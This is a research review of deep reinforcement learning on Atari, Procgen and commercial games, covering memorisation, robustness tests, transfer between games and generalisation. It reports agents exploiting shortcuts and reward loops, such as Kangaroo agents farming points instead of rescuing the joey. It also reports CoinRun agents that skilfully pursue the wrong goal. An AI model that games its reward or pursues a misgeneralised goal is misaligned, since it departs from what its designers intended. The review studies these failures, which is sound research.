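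*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that a superhuman agent should learn faster than people as well as outscore them. By that standard, an agent that needs 41 years of practice at *Skiing* does poorly.

### Memorised moves and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. In almost every game, the same sequence of button presses from the start leads to the same result, so an agent can get a high score by memorising a good sequence, without learning to react to the screen.

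*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes the Brute, a program built to exploit this. The Brute records the action sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for improvements. In an early comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues proposed a simple remedy called sticky actions. At every frame there is a 25% chance that the emulator ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action:

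$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 0.75 \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25 \end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the agent chooses and $A_t$ is the one the game carries out. If the agent keeps pressing the same button, the press takes effect within two frames about 94% of the time. A player who watches the screen hardly notices such delays, but they soon throw a memorised sequence off course:

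| Average score | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's performance collapsed and DQN's barely changed, which is good evidence that DQN was responding to the screen. In 2015, DeepMind had tried to prevent memorisation by starting each test with a random number of idle steps. That was a weaker safeguard because everything after the start remained predictable, and in *Freeway* the idle steps make no difference.

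These test rules can affect scores almost as much as the learning method. Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no special signal for a lost life, and its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the world record. That drop is nearly as large as the difference between DQN and Rainbow under the same rules.

Sticky actions don't change a game's opponents, colours or layouts, so the agent is tested on the same ones it saw in training. It can react to the screen and still depend on details that have little to do with playing well.

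### HackAtari: making the games easier

Blüml and colleagues tested for this by changing the games after training. An agent may fail a harder version of a game just because it is harder, so they concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or keep its difficulty the same. They did not have the games' source code, so their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. It can stop the cars in *Freeway*, remove the enemies in *Seaquest* or change the colour of the ball in *Breakout*. HackAtari includes more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

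The experiments covered 32 variations of 17 games. The agents included DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), and two other widely used RL methods, PPO and IMPALA, but not Agent57. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games and played the altered versions without further training.

For 15 of the games, Blüml and colleagues also recruited people online and analysed the results of 128 of them. After the practice period, each person played the original game for 15 minutes and one altered version for another 15. The table gives each score before and after the change:

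| Change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent freezes as the ball approaches the player | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| *Breakout*: red paddle and ball | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
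| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| *Star Gunner*: no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*. DQN lost more than half its score in 13 games. IMPALA held up best among the agents that learn from raw images, but Blüml and colleagues report that it still lost more than half its score in 10.

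Some changes raised the agents' scores. When the flying enemies in *Star Gunner* stood still, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106. An agent could also stay ahead of the people in the study after a large fall in its score, as IMPALA did with 76 points in the altered *Breakout*. IMPALA's average across all the variations stayed above the professional reference.

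Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and positions, or an image with the background removed, instead of the full screen. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still did. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees, were the least affected, and their performance fell by about 20% overall.

### Two shortcuts

In *Pong*, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the position of that paddle. Earlier attempts to explain one agent's decisions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agent was following the ball. HackAtari freezes the opponent whenever the ball travels towards the agent. The ball is as visible as before, but DQN and PPO went from winning by 18 or 19 points to losing by 15. IMPALA lost only 3 points, so the methods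 depended on this shortcut to different degrees.

Agents learned a different kind of shortcut in *Kangaroo*. The player is a mother kangaroo who climbs up to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. Punching monkeys also earns points, and Blüml and colleagues observe that agents prioritize this over the rescue. In a version without monkeys or coconuts, the way to the joey was safe, and people scored five times as much as in the original game, while the agents scored almost nothing.

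*Pong* is better evidence of faulty learning than *Kangaroo*, because the *Pong* agents relied on a cue that only happened to correlate with the ball. The *Kangaroo* agents collected points, as their training rewarded them for doing. Machado and colleagues had already warned that an agent can get a high score from a loop of small rewards while ignoring what people would see as the goal of the game.

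### Is this a fair test?

Defenders can reply that nobody trained these agents to cope with sudden changes. In every *Pong* game DQN trained on, the opponent's paddle was a reliable guide to the ball, so training didn't push DQN to learn anything else. People have a lifetime of experience with moving objects before they first play. If DQN practised against the frozen opponent, it would probably learn to win again.

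The comparison with people was also somewhat uneven. People always played the altered version second, after more practice, and could keep learning during its 15 minutes, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. The sample instructions that Blüml and colleagues reproduce, for *Freeway*, also mention that all the cars are stopped. With only eight or nine people per game on average, small gains such as the one in *Pong* could be chance, though large gains such as the one in *Kangaroo* are less likely to be.

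The reply succeeds as a defence of the learning method. Blüml and colleagues themselves distinguish the goal of a single algorithm that can learn many tasks from that of a trained agent that can handle variations of its task, and they tested only the second. Their results therefore don't undermine DQN's record as an algorithm. Their claim is also narrower than their title suggests, since a footnote limits "intelligence" to adapting to simplifications of this kind.

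The reply is much weaker as a defence of the trained agents. DQN's developers had described the challenge as using past experience in new situations, and a *Pong* player that loses because its opponent stands still has not met that challenge. The lack of suitable training explains the failure, which could not be predicted from a high score in the original game, but the failure still matters to anyone who wants to use such an agent where conditions change.

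### What 57 out of 57 is evidence for

Agent57 was an advance in the range of games one learning method could handle. Earlier agents were good either at exploring without rewards or at more ordinary games, but Agent57 could do both without a person adjusting it for each game. As with DreamerV3, the scores suggest that the method would work on other games of this type after fresh training, which for Agent57 could take billions of frames.

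Even this expectation goes a little beyond the evidence, because the 57 games were not new to the developers. Badia and colleagues measured each improvement on ten games from the same set, most of which earlier agents had failed at. In the original ALE experiments, researchers had guarded against this problem by choosing the settings on a few training games and testing on others. Machado and colleagues found that later researchers often skipped this step, and warned that methods could become fitted to the 60 or so games in common use.

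The result is not evidence of transfer, because each network played only the game it had trained on. Blüml and colleagues did not test Agent57, but DQN and its descendants failed on altered games, which is a reason to doubt that Agent57's networks would do much better.

The amount of practice Agent57 needed also makes its scores a weak guide to dangerous capabilities. It could fail at *Skiing* for billions of frames without consequence, and the emulator scored every attempt. Someone breaking into a real computer network gets far fewer tries, may set off an alarm with the first mistake, and has no score to learn from.

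## Single networks trained on many games, from Actor-Mimic to SIMA 2

Agent57 needed a separately trained network for each of the 57 games it played. Since 2015, researchers have also trained single networks to play many games. Reports of this work often conflate the claim that one network can do many tasks with the claim that learning some of those tasks helped it with the rest. A network can do many tasks without any such transfer between them, so transfer has to be tested separately.

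### How to measure transfer

To test for transfer, researchers give two copies of a network the same new game and the same amount of practice. One copy has already trained on other games, and the other starts with random weights. *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2017) compares such copies by three average scores: the average over the first 50,000 steps; the average over all of training, which mostly reflects learning speed; and the average after the score levels off.

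These measures can disagree. The table shows results for *Friends & Enemies*, a small grid game in which the player has to meet friendly characters and avoid hostile ones. Two of the networks had first trained on a slower version of the game:

| Score on the faster version | First 50,000 steps | Whole of training | After levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | −0.24 | 0.88 | 1.46 |
| DQN, trained on the slower version | 0.36 | 0.98 | 1.20 |
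| Actor-Mimic, trained on the slower version | 0.13 | 1.22 | 1.64 |

The DQN network with earlier training started better than one trained from scratch but finished worse, so the first column alone would indicate positive transfer and the last column alone negative transfer. Actor-Mimic, a method from 2015, beat training from scratch on all three measures here. When Narasimhan and colleagues moved it between less similar games, from *Friends & Enemies* to *Freeway* and from *Bomberman* to *Boulderchase*, its average over training was lower than that of a network trained from scratch both times.

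A stricter measure of starting performance is the score before any practice on the new game, which Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Task Engineering*, call zero-shot or "jumpstart" transfer. None of these measures includes the amount of earlier training. If that training took 50 million frames and saves 5 million on each new game, it takes ten new games to save as many frames as the training used.

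### Why games interfere with one another

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, and each step follows a gradient, which gives the direction that reduces the error fastest. When two games share the weights, a step that helps one may hurt the other. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients for games A and B and $\eta$ is the step size, a step taken for game A changes the error on game B by about

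$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta \, (g_A \cdot g_B)$$

When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the product in brackets is negative and the error on B goes up. For example, if a network has only two weights, with $g_A = (3, 1)$ and $g_B = (-2, 1)$, the product is −5, so training steps on either game increase the error on the other. Training on both at once follows the sum of the gradients, $(1, 2)$, which reduces the error on A and leaves the error on B unchanged.

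Differences in scale make the conflict worse. If larger scores in game B made its gradient ten times as long, the sum would become $(-17, 11)$, and every step would make the network worse at A. DQN replaces all rewards with −1, 0 or 1, but this only partly solves the problem, because some games give points far more often than others. With a discount factor of 0.99, a game that awards a point at every step has a discounted total of 100 points, while one that awards a point every hundred steps never has more than about 1.6. A 10% error is therefore 10 points in the first game and at most about 0.16 in the second, so the first game dominates training.

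The same action can also mean different things in different games. The Atari fire button shoots in *Space Invaders* but serves the ball in *Breakout*. A network can tell the games apart by their screens, but it has to keep the two meanings separate while using the same weights for both. Controls differ more among modern computer games. Luo and colleagues point out that an agent that has learned to press buttons may be of little use in a game where the player aims with a mouse.

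Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, trained an ordinary DQN network on eight Atari games at once. The network often played a few games, such as *Boxing* and *Enduro*, reasonably well but made little or no progress in others, such as *Breakout* and *Pong*. Performance hardly improved when they gave each game its own output and its own upper layer, so that the games shared only the layers that process images.

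### Actor-Mimic

Their solution was to let separate networks do the learning and then have one network copy them, a procedure known as distillation. It has three steps:

1. Train a separate DQN expert on each game.
2. Turn each expert's estimates into probabilities for its actions.
3. Let a single student network play all the games, and adjust it after each screen so that its probabilities move closer to the expert's.

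The second step deals with the problem of scale. The probability of action $a$ on screen $s$ is

$$\pi_E(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_E(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_E(s,a')/\tau}}$$

where $Q_E$ is the expert's estimate of future points and $\tau$ is a constant, which Parisotto and colleagues set to 1. If an expert values left, stay and right at 3, 2 and 1 points, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. They would be the same for values of 103, 102 and 101. The student therefore learns which action the expert prefers, and how strongly, but not how many points the game is worth.

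On eight games, a student network no larger than one expert reached stable play after about 5 million frames per game, while the experts had trained for up to 50 million. Parisotto and colleagues describe it as close to expert level on seven of the eight, which is somewhat generous, since its average score was 59% of the expert's in *Crazy Climber* and 68% in *Space Invaders*. It reached only 28% in *Seaquest*, where the expert itself played poorly. It beat the experts in *Atlantis*, *Breakout* and *Enduro*. The student needs trained experts to learn from, so the method doesn't reduce the total amount of training.

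Distillation has remained useful. *SEAgent* (2025) describes the same difficulty with agents that operate office-type software. A single agent trained directly on several programs did worse than specialists trained on one program each. But distilling the specialists into one model and then training that model further produced a generalist that beat their combined performance.

None of this yet shows that one game helped with another. For that, Parisotto and colleagues trained a larger student on 13 games and used its weights as the starting point for learning seven new ones. They tried two versions. One copied only the experts' actions, while the other also learned to predict the experts' internal features, meaning what their networks compute just before choosing an action. The comparison was a network of the same design with random weights. Each cell gives the average score after 5 million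 frames and then after 10 million:

| New game | Fresh start | Copied actions | Copied actions and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 203, 259 | 309, 311 | 173, 226 |
| *Star Gunner* | 1,508, 45,322 | 4,000, 53,642 | 36,070, 56,839 |
| *Video Pinball* | 10,383, 11,893 | 57,114, 123,337 | 15,409, 26,379 |
| *Krull* | 6,754, 6,005 | 7,277, 7,835 | 7,665, 6,923 |
| *Road Runner* | 26,639, 31,647 | 23,391, 31,416 | 18,099, 23,342 |
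| *Gopher* | 1,820, 1,539 | 1,029, 1,142 | 1,028, 982 |
| *Robotank* | 21, 34 | 17, 23 | 18, 23 |

Earlier training clearly sped up learning in *Breakout*, *Star Gunner* and *Video Pinball*, saving up to 5 million frames in each, or about four days on the graphics processor used. One of the 13 training games was *Pong*, and *Breakout* and *Video Pinball* also involve keeping a ball in play with a paddle, so the network could probably reuse what it had learned about finding the ball. Earlier training had no clear benefit in *Gopher*, where scores fluctuated a lot in every version. The pretrained networks learned *Robotank* more slowly than the fresh one did. It was the only first-person 3D game in the experiment, so skills from the other games may have been useless or even a hindrance.

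The gains also depended on what the student had copied. Copying features gave it a large early lead in *Star Gunner*, but in *Breakout* it was behind a network trained from scratch after 10 million frames. Training the student for too long on the first 13 games also hurt transfer, probably because it became too specialised in them. Actor-Mimic is good evidence that transfer between Atari games is possible, but the similarity of the games seems to have mattered more than their number.

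### IMPALA and DMLab-30

DeepMind's *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) dropped the separate teachers. It ran many copies of one agent on different tasks at the same time, and the copies sent their experience to a central network, which learned from all of it. The researchers tested it on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D worlds, including mazes, laser tag and following written instructions. The network received no label identifying the task.

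The IMPALA paper reports that its agent "exhibits positive transfer between tasks". The evidence is a comparison of one shared network with 30 separate networks, one for each task, using human-normalised scores capped at 100% per task. The separate networks averaged 44.5%, and the shared one 46.5%. A shared network whose training settings were adjusted automatically as it learned reached 49.4%.

The paper's claim rests mainly on the 49.4% figure, which mixes two causes. The separate networks did not have the automatic adjustment, and Espeholt and colleagues chose the same settings for all 30 instead of the best settings for each task. Comparing 46.5% with 44.5% is fairer, but that gap is small enough to be due to chance, since each figure comes from the best agent of its kind.

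The individual tasks make a better case. The best shared network beat the separate ones on 19 tasks, lost on 8 and tied on 3:

| Task | Random play | Separate network | Shared network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the object described in words | −0.1 | 324.6 | **593.1** | 389.5 |
| Find hidden goals in a large maze with obstacles | 2.6 | 39.5 | **71.0** | 119.5 |
| Laser tag, one opponent, small arena | −0.1 | −0.1 | **2.5** | 18.6 |
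| Laser tag, three opponents, small arena | −0.1 | **19.1** | 11.3 | 31.5 |
| Natural terrain, one large fixed map | 2.2 | **34.7** | 12.2 | 36.9 |

The two laser tag results are the most informative. Against a single opponent, the network trained only on that version learned nothing, perhaps because it hardly ever scored a hit by chance. The shared network could learn to aim against three opponents and use that skill against one, but it was worse than a specialist at the three-opponent version. The average score doesn't show that sharing helped some tasks and hurt others.

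On 57 Atari games, by contrast, separate networks did far better. With 200 million frames per game, they averaged 958% of the human reference, while one shared network averaged 177%, with a median of 60%. In *Asterix*, the separate network scored over 300,000 and the shared one about 2,600. But the shared network scored 21 in *Freeway* and 971 in *Enduro*, where the separate networks scored zero, although its settings again adjusted automatically and theirs did not. Sharing probably hurt performance so much more on Atari because the games have little in common beyond the joystick, while all the DMLab-30 tasks use the same 3D engine.

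### Atari's own game variants

If transfer depends on similarity, it should be easiest between variants of the same game. Many Atari cartridges came with official variants, designed to give players new challenges. Rusu and colleagues studied transfer from one variant to another, rather than a network trained on many games, using an improved version of DQN. They used all the variants of three games: 32 of *Space Invaders*, 24 of *Breakout* and 16 of *Freeway*. A variant might make the aliens invisible, narrow the player's paddle or add traffic.

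The variants combine a few changes in every possible way, which makes them suitable for an analysis of variance. This method separates the effect of each change from the effect of combining them. Suppose an agent scores 100 in the basic game, 80 with invisible aliens and 70 with faster bombs. If the two changes acted independently, the agent would score 50 with both. If it scores 20, the missing 30 points are an interaction. The analysis then checks whether such effects are large compared with the differences between agents on the same variant:

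$$F = \frac{\text{variance explained by a change or combination}}{\text{variance between agents on the same variant}}$$

A large $F$ is unlikely to arise by chance. Rusu and colleagues found strong interactions in all three games, both when they trained agents from scratch and when they tested agents from the basic game on the other variants. The exact significance levels may be somewhat unreliable, because for each variant they analysed the three best agents from a search over training settings, and the best agents tend to look more alike than a random sample would.

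For the zero-shot test, agents trained on the basic game for 200 million steps, then played every other variant without further practice. Their scores were compared with those of specialists trained for equally long on each variant. The agents transferred a surprising amount, especially in *Breakout*, but usually scored below the specialists. The most damaging changes were a wider cannon in *Space Invaders*, new scoring rules in *Breakout* and thicker traffic in *Freeway*. The transferred agents beat the specialists in timed *Breakout*, which moves like the ordinary game but shows a clock in place of the score. The specialists had learned this variant unusually badly, so a score above 100% of the specialist's can reflect a weak specialist.

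Rusu and colleagues then gave the agents 10 million steps of practice on each variant, a twentieth of what the specialists had received, and compared them with fresh networks given the same amount. In most cases, the pretrained agents beat both the fresh networks and their own zero-shot scores, though on *Freeway* the fresh networks also learned a good deal. The basic game was often not the best one to start from, particularly for variants with many changes. Picking the three best sources for each variant and switching between them at random would give a typical zero-shot score above 40% of the specialist's in all three games, but an agent facing a truly new game would not know which sources were best.

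An agent's skill can fail to transfer even when the game's rules stay the same. Hsu, Shen and Chen (2018), in *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation*, trained DQN on *Pong* and then inverted the colours. The agent scored −20.9, when the worst possible score is −21. A network trained with 30% of its screens inverted later learned a version with visual noise faster than either an untrained network or one trained on ordinary *Pong*.

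### Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer

By 2022, language models had shown that a large network could learn from huge collections of mixed text, and two groups at Google tried the same approach with actions. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, which learned 604 tasks with one set of weights. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. The network turns everything it receives into a sequence of tokens, the small units language models work with, and predicts the next one. Depending on the context, that token may be a word, a button press or a movement of a robot's joint.

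Gato is impressive evidence that one network can do many tasks, even ones with different inputs and outputs. But its total of 604 tasks does not measure transfer, because a network could reach that number even if each task had made the others slightly harder to learn.

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which Lee, Nachum and colleagues built at Google Research (*Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, 2022), is narrower but easier to interpret. They chose 46 Atari games in which DQN does much better than random play, trained the network on 41 and held out five: *Alien*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Pong*, *Space Invaders* and *Star Gunner*. During training, the network learned from recordings of DQN agents at every stage of their training, from beginner to expert, without playing any games itself. The recordings total 4.1 billion steps, or almost 160 billion tokens.

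A network that simply imitates these recordings will often play like a beginner. Lee and colleagues therefore trained it to predict the total future reward as well as the next action. When the network plays, it first picks a target for that total, favouring high ones, and then an action that fits the target. The adjusted score for a target $R$ is

$$\log P(R) + \kappa \, \frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}$$

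where $P(R)$ is the probability that the network gives to $R$, the range runs from −20 to 100, and $\kappa$ is 10. Compare targets of 80 and 20. The adjustment multiplies the odds of 80 over 20 by $e^5$, or about 148. If the network considered 80 a hundred times less likely than 20, it would now choose 80 slightly more often. A target with almost no chance still stays unlikely, which keeps the network from aiming at scores it has no idea how to reach.

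The largest version, with 200 million weights, averaged 126% of the human reference over the middle half of the 41 games, compared with 101% for the recordings it learned from. It beat plain imitation in 31 games. Larger versions did better than smaller ones, as with language models. Networks trained on a single game were still the best overall, so there is no sign that training on all 41 games made the network better at individual games. Lee and colleagues tested without sticky actions, the random delays that guard against memorised moves, so the scores were easier to reach than they might seem.

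The pretrained Decision Transformer was trained further on 1% of the recorded play for each held-out game. It did better than the other pretrained networks, and all of them beat a network trained from scratch on the same data. But the network trained from scratch used a different learning method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), so comparing it with the Decision Transformer can't separate the benefit of pretraining from that of a better method. Pretrained CQL also beat CQL trained from scratch, which is a cleaner comparison. This supports the claim that experience of other Atari games helped, but it leaves open how much it helped the Decision Transformer.

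It also tested learning speed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether such a network could adapt to a new game without further training. All their games share the same 18 actions and the same type of screen, which makes a new game easier than it would normally be.

### Agents built on pretrained models

Newer agents play commercial computer games, and many start from a model already trained on text and images. This training can help in ways that screen images alone cannot. Narasimhan and colleagues showed on a small scale that text can help by giving their network short descriptions of the characters in each game, such as "Red scorpion that moves up and down". On *Boulderchase*, a DQN network trained from scratch averaged 8.2 points over training. A planning network pretrained on *Bomberman* averaged 9.8 without the descriptions and 11.2 with them.

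Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) built SIMA 2 around Gemini, Google's language and image model. The agent follows instructions in many 3D games. Gemini was trained on text about axes, campfires and doors before the agent entered any game. If SIMA 2 gathers wood in an unfamiliar world, that ability may come from Gemini's general knowledge, from practice in other games, or from both.

NitroGen comes closer to isolating skill at the controls. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained NitroGen to imitate players in 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games, using software that inferred the players' button presses from the videos. It can fight in 3D action games, make precise jumps in 2D platform games and explore program-generated worlds. Luo and colleagues note that it takes no language instructions and reacts only to the recent past, so its skill in any game cannot come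 from understanding a written goal.

ByteDance's Game-TARS uses an ordinary keyboard and mouse, and it learned from over 500 billion tokens of game play, other agents' work, and general image and text data. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports about twice the previous best success rate in *Minecraft*, near-human results in web games that the agent had not trained on, and better results in first-person shooters than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The web games are the relevant test of generalisation, but comparing the agent with people shows how well it plays them, not how much its game training contributed. The comparison with general-purpose models does not isolate that contribution either, because those models differ from Game-TARS in much more than their experience of games.

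For agents like these, a network with random weights is no longer the only useful baseline. Researchers can also measure what practice in other games adds by testing the same pretrained model with and without it. Game2Player, one of several newer systems that Luo and colleagues survey, allows this comparison. Its developers had a coding agent turn web games into 568 practice environments, then trained a model with 9 billion weights on 307 hours of play. The model's progress on GameWorld, an independent set of games, rose from 30.0% to 53.1%. Because the base model was the same, the gain came from the added training, but it may reflect better handling of browser games in general as much as better reasoning about new rules.

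According to Luo and colleagues, a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues compared 120 combinations of data volume, variety of game worlds and model size. Early training improved performance across many worlds, apparently because the models were learning to use the controls. Later training mostly helped in the worlds they had practised in and in closely related ones. Training on a wider variety of worlds improved transfer to related worlds but did little for distant ones.

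Skill with a keyboard and mouse is relevant to dangerous capabilities because people use these controls for almost all computer work. *Game-TARS* presents game training as a route to agents that can operate any program. This skill could remove a practical obstacle for a model that already knows how to cause harm, but it would not supply that knowledge. A model that works by writing code or typing commands may not need the skill.

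Gamer, an agent trained partly on *Honkai: Star Rail*, raised its success on two unseen side quests from 34% and 48% to 80% and 84% after reinforcement learning. The quests were new tasks in a game it had already trained on, so the gains do not show transfer between games. According to Luo and colleagues, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to whole new browser games. They trained a small model on two or three games using distillation, as Actor-Mimic had. In two games it had never played, the model completed the first task in 26 and 24 of 30 attempts, compared with at most 19 and 12 for other methods. Every method scored zero on the second task in each game because it required surviving longer than the 100 steps the test allowed. On partial progress, the distilled model led in *Doodle Jump*, 39% to 24%, but trailed slightly in *GeoDash*, 58% to 60%.

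## Procgen and CoinRun: new levels of a familiar game

The new games in the last section differed from the training games in many ways at once, so it was hard to tell which differences an agent could handle. New levels of a single game are a cleaner test because the rules and controls stay the same.

A level generator is a program that turns a number, called a seed, into a level. In the platform game CoinRun, one seed might produce a short run with two pits, and another a long climb past monsters. A generator can supply almost unlimited levels, so it is easy to keep some out of training. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the standard split for Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. The agent trains on levels 0 to 199 of a game, then plays levels 200 and above.

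### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's average score on its training levels and its average score on held-out levels:

$$\text{gap} = \bar{R}_{\text{train}} - \bar{R}_{\text{held-out}}$$

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, gives figures for Heist, a maze game that pays 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise. The agents had trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels:

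| | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agents | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

The agents completed about 69% of the mazes they had practised on and 30% of the new ones. Random button presses did about as well on the new mazes, so Keshari could detect no skill that carried over to them. Without that comparison, the scores would suggest that the agents had kept a little under half of their skill.

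A small gap can be just as misleading. After a shorter training run with somewhat different settings, the gap in Heist was only 1.54 because the agents had learned less about their training levels. Their held-out score was no better. Keshari therefore recommends reporting the score of random play on both sets of levels.

The held-out score also depends on how the agent picks its actions. A policy gives each action a probability, and a tester can either draw actions at random with those probabilities or always take the most likely action. In Miner, another Procgen game, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on new levels with the first method and 0.60 with the second, while random play scored 1.17. One plausible reason is that an agent can repeat a useless move forever if it always takes the most likely action. Keshari checked the code behind twelve earlier Procgen studies. Eleven of them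 tested on held-out levels, and in nine of those the evaluation code did not specify which method to use.

### How many levels are enough?

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They wanted the variety of the Atari collection without its fixed levels. All 16 games use the same 15 actions and the same small colour image format, but each network trains on only one game.

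For each game, Cobbe and colleagues made training sets of different sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so an agent with 100 levels averaged 2 million steps on each, while one with 100,000 levels averaged 2,000.

In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. An earlier study of CoinRun alone, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 levels and some even with 16,000. By this standard, the two practice levels per game in the General Video Game AI experiments were far too few for a network to learn to handle a new layout.

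A bigger training set usually makes it harder for a network to do well on that set, because there is more to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues also found that in many Procgen games, the training score rose once the set passed a certain size. They attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which an agent uses what it learns on easy levels to make progress on hard ones. For example, an agent that has learned to jump over one pit has a chance of reaching the coin behind three, where random play would almost never earn a reward. This only works if what the agent learns on one training level carries over to another, and a larger set encourages that by providing more easy steps and leaving less to gain from memorising.

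In a second experiment, the levels always came in the same order. The agent started at the first level, moved to the next when it completed one, and returned to the first when it failed, much as in an Atari game. It became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, they found that the agent had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This strengthens the doubts about Atari scores, because sticky actions don't change a game's levels.

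There are other remedies besides training on more levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks did better on new levels. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, improved on this with a small design change that averages each of the network's internal image maps into a single number. This makes the network less sensitive to where on the screen an object appears. It scored 17% higher on new levels than the usual network, with 35% fewer weights. Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, gave agents recordings of earlier play to imitate. In two Procgen games, the variety of the recordings mattered more than the quality of the play.

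### Learning the generator instead of the game

Procgen's training and test levels come from the same program, so an agent may do well on both by learning the kind of level this program makes.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues could check this because they used four General Video Game AI games that already had five human-designed levels each. They studied those levels and wrote a generator for each game. In *Zelda*, where the player takes a key to a door while avoiding enemies, a network trained on one human-designed level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level and roughly zero on the other four. Training on four of the levels raised the score on the fifth to only 1.91.

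Other networks got a newly generated level for each attempt. In one version, the difficulty ranged from 0 to 1, rising by 0.01 after each win and falling by 0.01 after each loss. In *Frogs*, a game of crossing roads and rivers, an agent trained this way started with easy levels and went on to win 57% of the hardest ones, while an agent trained only on the hardest levels never learned to win.

The table shows the agents that did best on the hardest generated levels, with the highest possible score for comparison:

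| | New generated levels | Human-designed levels, average |
|---|---|---|
| *Solarfox* | 32.4 of 51.8 | 28.4 of 46.0 |
| *Zelda* | 4.5 of 6.9 | 2.4 of 8.4 |
| *Boulderdash* | 8.3 of 29.8 | 7.0 of 50.0 |
| *Frogs* | 0.57 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The *Solarfox* agent earned about 62% of the possible points on both generated and human-designed levels, although this result comes from a single training run. The *Zelda* agent fell from 66% on generated levels to 29% on human-designed ones. The *Frogs* agent never won on the human-designed levels, even though the rules were the same. A test on new generated levels alone would have made this agent look fairly capable. Justesen and colleagues call this overfitting "on a higher level", because the agents had adapted to the generator rather than to particular levels.

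### The coin experiment

In all these tests, the agents failed because they played badly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found agents that played skilfully but pursued the wrong goal.

In CoinRun, the player starts on the left and has to get past pits and monsters to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only points available, and ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, enough to make them reliably good at new levels of this type. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place and tested the agents without further training.

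The agents avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the network contains a desire or an explicit representation of a goal.

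Counting collected coins can hide the problem because many coins lie in the agent's path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A simple script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the agent left the coin in plain view behind it and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

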